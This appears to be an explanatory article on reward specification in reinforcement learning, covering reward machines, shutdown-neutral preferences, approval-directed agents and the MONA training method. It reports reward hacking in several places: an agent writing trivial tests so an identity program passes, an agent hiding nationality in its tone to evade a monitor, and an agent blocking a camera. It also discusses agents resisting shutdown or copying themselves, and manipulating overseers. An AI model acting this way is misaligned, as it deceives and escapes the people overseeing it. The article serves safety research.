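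A designer might respond by favoring one of the two good policies. If the agent gets 1 point each time it puts the day first, DD has the highest return and produces a working program. But MM has a return of 0, while DM, which produces a broken program, has a return of 1. An agent that has learned MM would therefore increase its return by breaking the program. Training often stops short of the best policy, so the reward function also has to rank the other policies sensibly.

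Abel and colleagues' proofs also contain a more general test. If a Markov reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies, it must be possible to turn any policy in the set into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. DD and MM fail this test because both routes between them pass through a broken program.

It is less clear how often real tasks fail in this way. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of policies for each setting of some very small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble the tasks people care about, so the percentages can't be applied to real tasks, but the result suggests that the problem isn't limited to contrived cases.

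### Adding memory

In the date example, one bit of memory solves the problem. Let the bit *b* record the format in the first file, and let the reward for the second file be 1 if the agent's choice matches *b* and 0 otherwise. DD and MM now have a return of γ, and DM and MD have a return of 0. The reward function is Markov again because the step it evaluates now includes the first file's format.

Whether a goal "depends on history" therefore depends on how the designer describes the state. A full description of the disk would include the contents of the first file, so the bit was already in the world, but the reward function had no access to it. In the deletion example, the disk may hold no record of whether the agent asked, so someone has to add one.

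A reward machine supplies such memory systematically. It has a small set of internal states, moves between them when certain events occur, and gives a reward at each move. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, illustrate this with a mining game in which the agent must find equipment, then dig up gold or platinum, then take it to a market. The machine starts in one state, moves to a second when the agent finds equipment, and then to a third or fourth depending on the metal. When the agent reaches the market, the machine gives a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum, but nothing if the agent skipped the equipment or stepped into a trap. An ordinary learning algorithm can solve the task if it receives the machine's state along with the agent's position. A standard reward machine can't represent noisy rewards, such as a varying market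 price, so Corazza and colleagues extend the method to handle them.

Designers can also write the goal as a formula in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until", and have software build the machine. For example, the formula (¬delete) U ask is true if the agent asks at some point and deletes nothing before then. Its machine needs three states, for "has not asked", "has asked" and "deleted too early". *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard construction, which combines each environment state *s* with a machine state *q* to form a pair (*s*, *q*). Rewards and transitions are Markov in these pairs. The paper also extends the language so that formulas can refer directly to numbers and data, such as a robot's distance from a box or the weight of its load. Earlier methods required a programmer to write separate code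 for each such condition.

If an agent is rewarded only when a formula is true, it may practise for a long time without receiving any reward. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, give partial credit between 0 and 1. "A and B" gets the smaller of the two values, and "eventually A" gets the highest value A reaches. They report that graded rewards did at least as well as true-or-false rewards in their experiments and better in some environments. But partial credit can change the goal. Suppose one repair is certain to pass 8 of 10 tests, and another has a 70% chance of passing all 10 and otherwise passes none. Under "eventually all tests pass", the true-or-false reward favours the second repair, with an expected reward of 0.7 against 0. A graded reward equal to the fraction of tests passed favours the first, with 0.8 against 0.7.

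Adalat and Belardinelli also offer a way to keep a hundred tidy edits from outweighing a deleted database, as they could in a plain sum of rewards. Once the agent violates a safety condition, their monitor gives a fixed penalty or zero reward for the rest of the episode, so later good work cannot make up for the harm.

Some goals need more memory than a finite machine has. For example, "close every file you open" requires a count of open files, which no finite machine can keep if the count has no limit. Even when a finite machine exists, its size in the worst case grows double-exponentially with the number of basic conditions in the formula. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) replace the machine with a neural network that reads the history so far and predicts whether the agent will eventually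 satisfy the formula. The agent uses the network's internal features as its memory. They prove that this can work as well as the true machine, assuming that different machine states lead to measurably different chances of success. The reward still comes from checking the finished history against the specification, so an error in the network may weaken the agent's memory but does not change what the agent is rewarded for.

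False inputs remain a problem for all of these methods. A reward machine reads labels such as "asked" or "tests passed", so an agent that can produce a false label can move the machine into a rewarded state. Evaluating the history helps if the history includes the act of producing the false label and the specification penalises that act.

### Conditions for the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues determine exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They represent a goal as a ranking of lotteries over finite histories. A ≽ B means that lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, A ∼ B means that they are equally good, and t·A means that step t happens first and A follows. They place five conditions on this ranking. The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the fifth is new.

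| Condition | In symbols | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | The user can't compare a gain in privacy with a gain in speed |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | The user prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for 0 < p < 1 | Save time, subject to a limit on average cost |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p from 0 to 1 | The same limit on average cost |
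| Temporal indifference | u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)] | Use the same date format in both files |

The last row uses a utility function u for readability. Bowling and colleagues state the condition without one, as an indifference between two lotteries:

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ∼ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

Here γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. They prove that a ranking meets all five conditions exactly when there are rewards and discounts such that

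u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every step t and every history h that follows it. The utility of a history is then the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest.

If completeness or transitivity fails, no assignment of single numbers can reproduce the ranking, because any two numbers can be compared and their order never forms a cycle. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out a drawback of accepting these axioms, which is that a reward function can't represent goals whose values are incomparable or incommensurable.

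A spending limit can make preferences violate independence. Suppose a user wants to save as many hours as possible, provided the average cost is at most $10. Repair A saves 1 hour and costs $10. Repair B saves 5 hours and costs $20, which is over the limit, so the user prefers A. Now let a coin toss decide between the repair and doing nothing, which saves no time and costs nothing. With A, the user saves half an hour on average for $5. With B, the user saves 2.5 hours for $10, which is within the limit, so the preference reverses. These preferences also violate continuity. The user ranks A above doing nothing and doing nothing above B, but any lottery that combines A with a tiny chance of B costs more than $10 on average, so no probability makes such a lottery exactly as good as doing nothing. Bowling and colleagues construct similar examples for decision problems with constraints.

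Temporal indifference requires that past events not reverse the ranking of possible futures. In the date example, let A be the choice of D in the second file and B the choice of M. The equation requires u(A) − u(B) to be positive after D in the first file, where A is better, and negative after M, where B is better. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had earlier shown that memoryless preferences of this kind lead to a reward for each step and a multiplier on the future return, and that plain sums of rewards require a stronger condition.

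Losing the fifth condition does less damage than losing the others. If the first four hold, the designer can still define a reward for step t after history h as the change in utility that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, apart from a constant. Bowling and colleagues note that the agent may not be able to compute them, since they can require a perfect memory of everything that has happened. In the date example, one bit of memory is enough. So whether the reward hypothesis is true depends a lot on what the agent can remember. It also depends on whether an incomplete or constrained set of preferences counts as a genuine goal, which more memory does not settle.

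### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask the same kind of question about three classes of task that designers might want. They require the reward function to rank all policies correctly, because it is often impossible to find the best policy in complex environments.

They prove that one Markov reward function can replace several, each for a different objective, only if the designer's ranking of policies corresponds to a weighted sum of the objectives' expected returns. This rules out giving one objective absolute priority over another, or maximising whichever objective is doing worst, apart from degenerate cases. Suppose policy P has expected returns of 10 for speed and 0 for safety, Q has 0 and 10, and R has 5 and 5. A designer who judges each policy by its worst objective ranks R above both P and Q. But with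 weights a and b, the three scores are 10a, 10b and 5a + 5b. The last is the average of the first two, so no choice of weights ranks R above both P and Q.

Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that keeping several rewards separate lets a designer express more, including any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. In the date example, with no discount, let one reward be +1 for choosing D in the first file and −1 for choosing D in the second, and let the other be its negative. The matching policies have a return of 0 on both rewards, while each mismatched policy has a return of −1 on one of them. A rule that neither return may be negative therefore accepts only the matching policies. The restriction to deterministic policies is important because an agent that picks each format at random would also average 0 on both rewards, yet would break the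 program half the time.

Skalse and Abate illustrate risk aversion with a choice between a certain return of 5 and a 50% chance of 11. The gamble has a higher expected return, 5.5, but a cautious designer might prefer the certain 5. Economists would represent this preference by applying a concave function to the total return, so that extra gains count for less. Skalse and Abate show that no new Markov reward function can do this in general. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the new rewards rank every possible history in the same order as the old ones, the new return is the old one multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. They acknowledge exceptions in some environments, such as those where paths never rejoin after they split, but using these exceptions requires the designer to know the environment in detail.

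Memory can help an agent reduce risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, with no variance. If the designer subtracts more than 2 points from the average total per unit of variance, the second policy scores higher, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first number.

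Skalse and Abate's third class, modal tasks, concerns what the agent *could* do, as in "always be able to restore the backup." An agent can satisfy this without ever restoring the backup, so a record of what happened may not show whether it complied. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which a restore is possible and reward the agent for staying in them. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward function exists for any modal task in any one environment, but for a truly modal task, no single function works in all environments. They argue that listing the states by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in environments the designer doesn't fully understand. A system that learned the environment's rules could compute the list itself, but its evaluation would then depend on the accuracy of its model, as in Hibbard's proposal.

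Moving from single steps to histories therefore solves only some of these problems. A utility function over histories can handle risk and the order of events, but it can't express a limit on average cost. That limit applies to the whole lottery, and we can't tell from a single history whether the agent kept to it.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of writing an objective and find none clearly best. Reward machines, temporal logic and rewards averaged over unlimited time can each express tasks that the other two can't. The most expressive options can express everything that those below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them in general. More recent work tends to add to the list, such as a 2025 method, cited by Abel and Ho, that gives the agent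 a running total so that a designer can ask it to keep its return within a range.

### When histories permit too much

A utility function over histories can favour an hour of renaming a variable back and forth, and a more general version of that function makes any policy π optimal. Let u(h) be 1 if every action in history h is one that π might have chosen at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π is then certain to get the maximum utility. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has used this construction to argue that we cannot predict from the claim "a rational agent maximises expected utility" alone that an advanced AI system will pursue goals in any recognisable sense.

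The objection is correct, but it applies to more than histories. Skalse and Abate observe that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward function. The designer can assign a reward of 1 to the action the policy would take and 0 to every other action. Both constructions are so permissive because the utility or reward can depend directly on the agent's actions.

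One response is to restrict utility to the final state. A consistent preference between two repairs with the same end result would then count as evidence against the description. But this works only if states are described coarsely, for example by whether the program works and how much the user pays, and not by the computer's log. If the state includes a log of every command, each sequence of actions leaves a different final state, and a function of the final state can reward any sequence. Leaving the log out therefore requires a justification.

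Requiring simplicity is another way to restore content. The function that rewards agreement with π takes about as long to write down as π does, so it explains nothing beyond what the policy already explains. The number of internal states a reward machine needs is a rough measure of complexity. Checking "use the same date format" takes only a few states, while checking that an agent followed an exact script of 1,000 different actions takes about 1,000. A simple utility function that correctly predicts complicated behaviour is therefore a substantial discovery. However, simplicity depends on the available concepts. "The program works" is one label if somebody has already built a detector for it, and a very long formula otherwise.

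Changing an agent's circumstances also helps distinguish a goal from a habit. Abel and Ho describe a standard psychology experiment in which researchers move the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops going to the old place seems to have been looking for water, while one that keeps going there may only have a habit. The same test would separate an agent that is trying to produce a working program from one that repeats a sequence of edits. Either agent's edits can maximise *some* utility function over histories, but only the first agent's behaviour follows from the same simple function before and after the change.

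Permissiveness is less of a problem for designers, since they want to be able to ask for many kinds of behaviour. But the most general method requires them to already know the policy they want. They need a restricted class of histories or preferences that they can specify briefly and that still changes behaviour in an important way.

### Preferences only between histories of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed such a restriction to prevent agents from resisting shutdown. He would train them to have preferences only between histories of the same length, where a history ends when the agent is shut down. The agent would prefer a good history to a bad one of the same length, but it would have no preference between a short history and a long one.

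Suppose the coding agent can spend some effort on blocking its shutdown. If it doesn't, it has a 90% chance of an early shutdown. Blocking lowers this to 5% but leaves less time for useful work. The work has these values:

| | Value if shut down early | Value if shut down late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not block | 5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Block | 4 | 9 | 8.75 |

An agent that maximises expected value blocks the shutdown because doing so makes the longer history much more likely. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately at each length. Not blocking is better at both, by 5 to 4 in the early case and 10 to 9 in the late case. Thornley adds the principle that the agent never chooses an option that is worse at some length and no better at any other, so it does not block.

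These preferences must be incomplete. Suppose instead that the agent ranked every pair of histories and was indifferent whenever their lengths differed. It would be indifferent between a long history worth 10 and a short one worth 5, and also between that short history and a long one worth 9. By transitivity, it would then be indifferent between the two long histories, although it is supposed to prefer the one worth 10. No utility function over histories can represent the preferences Thornley wants, so he deliberately gives up the completeness axiom.

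It is not obvious how to train an agent to lack a preference. Thornley and his colleagues take random choice between lengths as a sign of it, and reward the agent for varying its choices over a series of short episodes that it does not remember from one to the next. The reward for episode *i* is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length in the series, and k is the number of possible lengths. The value of the coins the agent collects is c, and m is the maximum it could collect at the length it chose. Dividing by m stops long episodes from giving a higher reward just because they contain more coins, and the power of λ reduces the reward each time the agent repeats a length.

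Suppose there are two lengths and two episodes, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects every coin. The first episode pays 1. The second pays about 0.949 if the agent repeats its choice and 1.054 if it switches. If it chooses the long option with probability p each time, its expected reward in the second episode is about

0.949 + 0.105 × 2p(1 − p)

This is highest when p is one half. A Markov reward function can't make random choice the only best policy, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well. Here, though, the reward depends on earlier episodes that the agent can't see. The method is in a sense the reverse of a reward machine, which gives the agent the memory that its reward depends on. If Thornley's agent could see its earlier choices, it would alternate instead of choosing randomly.

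In 2024, Thornley and his colleagues tested the rule on simple agents in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. They measured the share of available coins that an agent collected at each length, and the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the agent chooses each half the time. The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to vary the length, so the rule can produce the intended behaviour in a simple setting. But an agent that presses a button half the time may have learned only a habit specific to buttons, and the argument about blocking shutdown holds only if the agent lacks the preference when it plans in unfamiliar situations.

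Even an agent with the right preferences might prevent its own shutdown. The principle excludes blocking shutdown when doing so makes the outcome worse at some length and better at none. It does not exclude blocking that does not make the outcome worse at any length. If the agent can do better work at every length by copying itself to many servers, then under the principle it prefers to do so, although this may also make it much harder to shut down. Whether copying counts as preventing shutdown then depends largely on whether shutdown means ending the original process or all its copies.

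An agent with incomplete preferences can also make a series of permissible swaps that leaves it worse off than it started. It might swap a long history worth 10 for a short one worth 5, since it has no preference between them, and then swap that for a long history worth 9. It can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. It would then refuse the second swap and keep the short history, as would an agent that preferred the short history. The more such choices an agent faces, the more its past choices may determine which length it picks, and it is unclear how much of the intended neutrality would remain in a capable agent that plans far ahead.

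## Evaluating actions and reasoning steps instead of results

An overseer who scores a whole history has to wait until it is over. A coding agent may take thousands of steps, and some may change the tests or records that a reviewer would use to judge the others. An overseer could instead judge each action when the agent proposes it, before its consequences occur.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out this idea in 2014 and called it approval-directed agents. He imagines an agent, Arthur, who estimates how an overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think are good, while an agent that pursues a result plays the moves most likely to win.

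Christiano argues that evaluating actions requires less of Hugh, the overseer, than evaluating results. Judging results could in principle require an opinion on the entire future, including societies very unlike ours. To judge an action well enough to guide Arthur, the agent, Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows. Developers could start with simple agents and ordinary people as overseers, then improve both together. Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will work carelessly, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good the decisions can be.

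Hugh's ratings have to show how much better one action is than another, as well as which is best. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, the bridge still has an expected rating of 0.99 but the detour has 0.999, so Arthur takes the detour. As with a utility function, the gaps between the numbers determine how much risk the agent accepts.

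Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, then of the nonprofit Ought, made a related case in 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which places AI systems on a spectrum. At one end are systems whose designers split a task into reasoning steps that people can understand and supervise. At the other are systems optimised as a whole for their final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that people already trust a lot of work because of how others did it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

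Stuhlmüller and Byun give two main reasons to prefer supervising the process. The first is that for some important tasks, such as thirty-year forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, data on results is expensive or impossible to get. A field that trains only on results will therefore progress faster on tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, than on these. The second is that measures of results don't fully distinguish things that are good from things that seem good, and a capable enough system will exploit the difference. They concede that training the whole system on any single metric can almost always improve performance on that metric. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones.

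### Three things called process supervision

Researchers use the term "process supervision" for at least three methods, and one of them still evaluates results. In that method, a step's score is a prediction of whether the final answer will be correct. A common way to calculate it is to have a model finish the task many times from that step and count how often it succeeds:

score(*h*) = P(the final result passes the check | history *h* so far)

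Scoring each step by the fraction of attempts that pass the final check after it estimates the value function for a reward that arrives at the end. This method needs no human labels and helps identify which steps mattered during training, but any fault in the final check carries over into the step scores. Suppose the coding agent writes its own tests and then a program. After it writes trivial tests, all ten attempts to finish the task pass, but after it writes thorough tests, only six of ten do. The trivial tests therefore score 1 and the thorough tests 0.6, because the quantity being evaluated is still the test report, even though every step has its own score.

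In another method, a person or model judges whether each step is sound on its own. A mistake in algebra gets a low mark even if a later mistake cancels it out. These marks don't depend on the final result, but training may still add them up across the steps, together with a reward for the result, and adjust early steps to raise the total. The agent can then gain by taking a slightly lower mark on one step to get a much higher one later.

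Approval without optimisation across steps prevents this exchange. The overseer judges how much an action is likely to help with the rest of the task, and training adjusts the action using that judgement alone. So a designer has to decide separately where a step's score comes from and how far back training carries later scores.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the last of these methods into a training procedure at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action *a* in state s_i should maximise

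r(s_i, *a*) + E[γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + …]

where the terms in brackets are the rewards of later steps. MONA replaces this with

r^I(s_i, *a*) + r^A(s_i, *a*)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Dropping the later rewards without adding approval would leave the agent with no reason to do preparatory work. The trainers record whole episodes, split them into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run a standard training algorithm as if each step were a complete episode.

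Farquhar and colleagues designed this to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return only by combining at least two steps. In one of their experiments, an agent writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program, which earns a reward for the share of those tests it passes. A language model also rates the tests, and this rating counts for a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose the model rates thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the agent's programs pass 60% of thorough tests and all of the trivial ones.

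| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because it compares the totals. When MONA trains the agent to write tests, it compares only the ratings, 0.09 and 0.08, so it favours thorough tests. It then trains the agent to write the best program it can for whatever tests it has. Ordinary training would favour trivial tests even if the rater gave them 0, since their total would still be 1.00, against 0.69 for thorough tests. The designer could give the ratings more weight, but to choose the right weight they would have to know how much a hack might earn later, which they don't need to know to use MONA.

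Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point with the causal influence diagrams that Everitt and colleagues used to analyse reward tampering. In the diagram for ordinary training, arrows lead from an action through all later states to all later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the objective for an action includes only the current reward and approval, so the agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones.

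The proof does not rule out every problem. The agent still gains by misleading the overseer about the action it is proposing. It might also take a step that sets up a hack because the step happens to look good, or because it has acquired long-term aims that training didn't directly reward.

A designer can compromise by letting training account for the next few rewards. Longer horizons generally produce more capable agents and more opportunities for hacking, but not always. For example, Farquhar and colleagues construct a small environment where an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

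### Tests, loans and a camera

In the programming experiment, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on 649 problems and set aside another 500 for evaluation. They ran each method with ten random seeds. After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was reward hacking heavily. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. The MONA agent's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

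Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They acknowledge that this probably affected what it explored. The result also depended on the rater, which they had told to check whether tests were correct. In an interview, the AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, who worked on the experiment, why trivial but correct tests wouldn't score just as well. Lindner replied that the rater probably also favored more comprehensive tests to some extent, and that the researchers had not tried a rater that looked only at correctness. If the two kinds of test had received equal ratings, MONA would have neither encouraged nor discouraged preparing a hack.

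The second experiment involved loan applications. The agent summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor, another copy of Gemini, penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The researchers generated the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality ("accept" for Welsh applicants and "reject" for English ones) but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can earn at most

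0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The MONA agent reached roughly this level in the five runs, and the agent with ordinary training went well above it. Both kept the monitor's average penalty below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find out what the agents were using, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. This made the ordinary agent's decisions much less accurate and had no effect on the MONA agent's. The ordinary agent had learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described one Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed her nationality to English, it wrote that the same figures needed "careful consideration".

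The third experiment used Camera Dropbox, a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to push in one box, which the camera detects, ending the episode. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Ordinary training ended with this hack in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% for the hack and 99.9% for the intended behaviour.

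The researchers computed the approval in this experiment from a policy that already did the task as intended, which made it unrealistically good. The result therefore shows that MONA can follow good approval, but not that people could supply it. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the one-step agent performed the task less reliably, though a somewhat longer horizon could restore its performance without hacking. They also started MONA from a policy that always hacked, and training removed the hack, which suggests that MONA doesn't succeed only because its agents never find the hack.

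### Keeping results out of approval

A one-step horizon doesn't help if the approval depends on the final result. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by changing how they scored the loan summaries. They gave each summary to a fixed model that made the decision, and used the reward for that decision as approval of the summary. The agent again learned to encode nationality in its tone, and the fixed model's decisions followed the tone. Because this approval predicted the final result, it rewarded anything that led to a correct decision, including the hidden signal.

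A more encouraging theorem in the paper shows that MONA produces an optimal policy if the approval for each action equals the return that an optimal policy would go on to earn. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore need not be weak. But the same problem arises here if the return comes from a flawed reward function. The optimal policy may then exploit the flaw, in which case approval calculated from that return will train the agent, one step at a time, to do the same.

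Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. They used the second in their main experiments.

| Source of approval | How a multi-step hack could return |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | The overseer would have to plan the hack |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer would have to value the preparation without seeing its purpose |
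| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, estimates the action's value | Traders may notice the hidden signal and predict a high reward without warning the overseer |
| The overseer finishes the task, usually in a simulator, and scores the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing the hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can use any hack that also works in the simulator |
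| The agent finishes the task in the real world | This is ordinary training again |

The safest method is also the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the plan. Methods further down the table let the agent use strategies the overseer couldn't have carried out, but approval then depends more on whether a strategy works and less on whether the overseer understands why it works.

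### What happens to performance

The best-known comparisons of step and result scoring used mathematics problems. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on primary-school word problems. Training on final answers produced about as many correct answers as training on people's judgements of each step, with less labelling. But to get sound reasoning, they needed either step judgements or a reward model that imitated those judgements. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.4% of their best system's had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work.

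Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger advantage in 2023, on competition problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps and trained a reward model on them. This model selected a correct solution from many candidates for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on final answers. They used the reward models only to select among finished solutions, so they did not test what happens when a system trains against the step scores for a long time.

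The AI developer DeepSeek was less positive about scoring steps in its January 2025 report on R1, a model it trained mainly by checking final answers. When it tried this, it had trouble defining a step and judging whether one was correct. It also reported that a learned step scorer leads to reward hacking. These are practical problems for any method that trains on step scores, including MONA. However, mathematics is a favourable case for result scoring, because a program can check the answer and the agent usually can't influence the check.

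MONA is meant for tasks where the final score is less trustworthy. On such tasks, an agent can do better work but score lower, as in the programming experiment. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, which they think developers can still monitor and correct. They expect it to become useful when agents are capable enough to hide hacks from their overseers.

In a small study, posted as an unreviewed preprint in March 2026, Heath used a learned model to supply the approval in Camera Dropbox. He trained one classifier to predict whether a step belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to a hack, and used the difference between their outputs as the reward. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the exact approval in the original data.

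This is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to hack it. Heath acknowledges this, and also that he ran most configurations only once and for no more than 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. With more training, his agents might have learned the task, the hack or both. He also trained his classifiers on examples in which he already knew which behaviour was a hack, and an overseer who could always tell would have less need for MONA.

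### Good actions that overseers don't recognise

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks the loss of performance could be severe. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, considers Holden Karnofsky's version, in which an AI thinks in isolation up to a time limit and then proposes an action. Overseers score a small fraction of these proposals before anyone carries them out. Byrnes accepts that this solves a narrow problem. If an AI gains money or influence in ways its overseers don't notice, training will not strengthen the behaviour just because it worked. But he doubts the resulting AI could do anything significant.

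One of his reasons is that overseers lack context. Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but an overseer would have to know the design almost as well as the agent does to see why. The overseer has to prefer it to perhaps a thousand similar questions that wouldn't advance the project, not just find it sensible, because the agent has no reason of its own to choose the useful one. To gain that much knowledge, the overseer might have to redo much of the work.

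Requests for information are also hard to evaluate. Byrnes imagines an agent that proposes to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about one of the rules. The overseer can't tell whether the agent is really unsure, so training rewards purchases that look likely to resolve doubts, whether or not the agent has them. Training on results would handle this better, since an agent that bought useless documents would spend money without improving its work.

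Both sides also discuss move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It baffled experts at first and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. Filan suggested that the example is less damaging than it seems, because commentators found the move unusual but didn't dismiss it. He said some other surprising moves by Go programs make sense to people once they look about ten moves ahead. Lindner added that judging is often easier than inventing, and that he regularly recognises good research proposals he would not have come up with himself.

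A theorem in the MONA paper gives this reply some support. If approval equals the return that an expert would earn after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert, as measured by the reward function. It can consider actions that the expert wouldn't have chosen and pick the one that leaves the expert in the best position. It is unclear how far the agent would surpass the expert in practice. Filan proposed to find out by training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur, which would be a good test because the result of a Go game is not in dispute.

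These replies work better for move 37 than for the aeroplane. Everyone at a Go board can see the whole position, so a judge who thinks for long enough has the same information as the player. On a long project, much of the relevant information may be known only to the agent, which worked it out along the way. The agent can explain its reasons, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting it do so before the overseer scores an action makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

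### Persuading the judge

Byrnes expects training to make the agent's explanations gradually more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and sometimes false where the overseer can't check them. He still considers this much less dangerous than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape, because the agent is only trying to get a high score for its next proposal.

Readers of Christiano's original proposal raised a more extreme version of this worry. If Arthur could search through every possible action, it might find one whose description would manipulate Hugh as he read it. Christiano proposes keeping the overseer more capable than the process that suggests actions, for instance by having earlier AI systems help Hugh. This makes such an action harder to find, but a long enough search could still find one.

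An overseer can also be misled by their own forecast. Filan, drawing on an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo, gave the example of an AI that sets up a new corporate structure that makes profits through fraud. An overseer who foresees the profits but not the fraud may reward it. One who foresees both will reject it, and one who can't see how the structure would help won't reward it. Lindner thought such a partial forecast unlikely when a person thinks through a plan for themselves, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market. It seems more likely when a plan involves delegating work to other people or programs, because the overseer may know what they are supposed to achieve but not how they will do it.

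Scoring results could correct some of these mistakes. Suppose the overseer approves of a tidy change to a shop's database that makes the checkout slower. Under result scoring, lost sales would lower the return even if nobody knew the cause. Under MONA, the agent will keep making such changes until the overseer notices the problem and scores them differently. Overseers can recover some of the missing information by learning from past results, but only if the failure is visible and they trace it to the right action.

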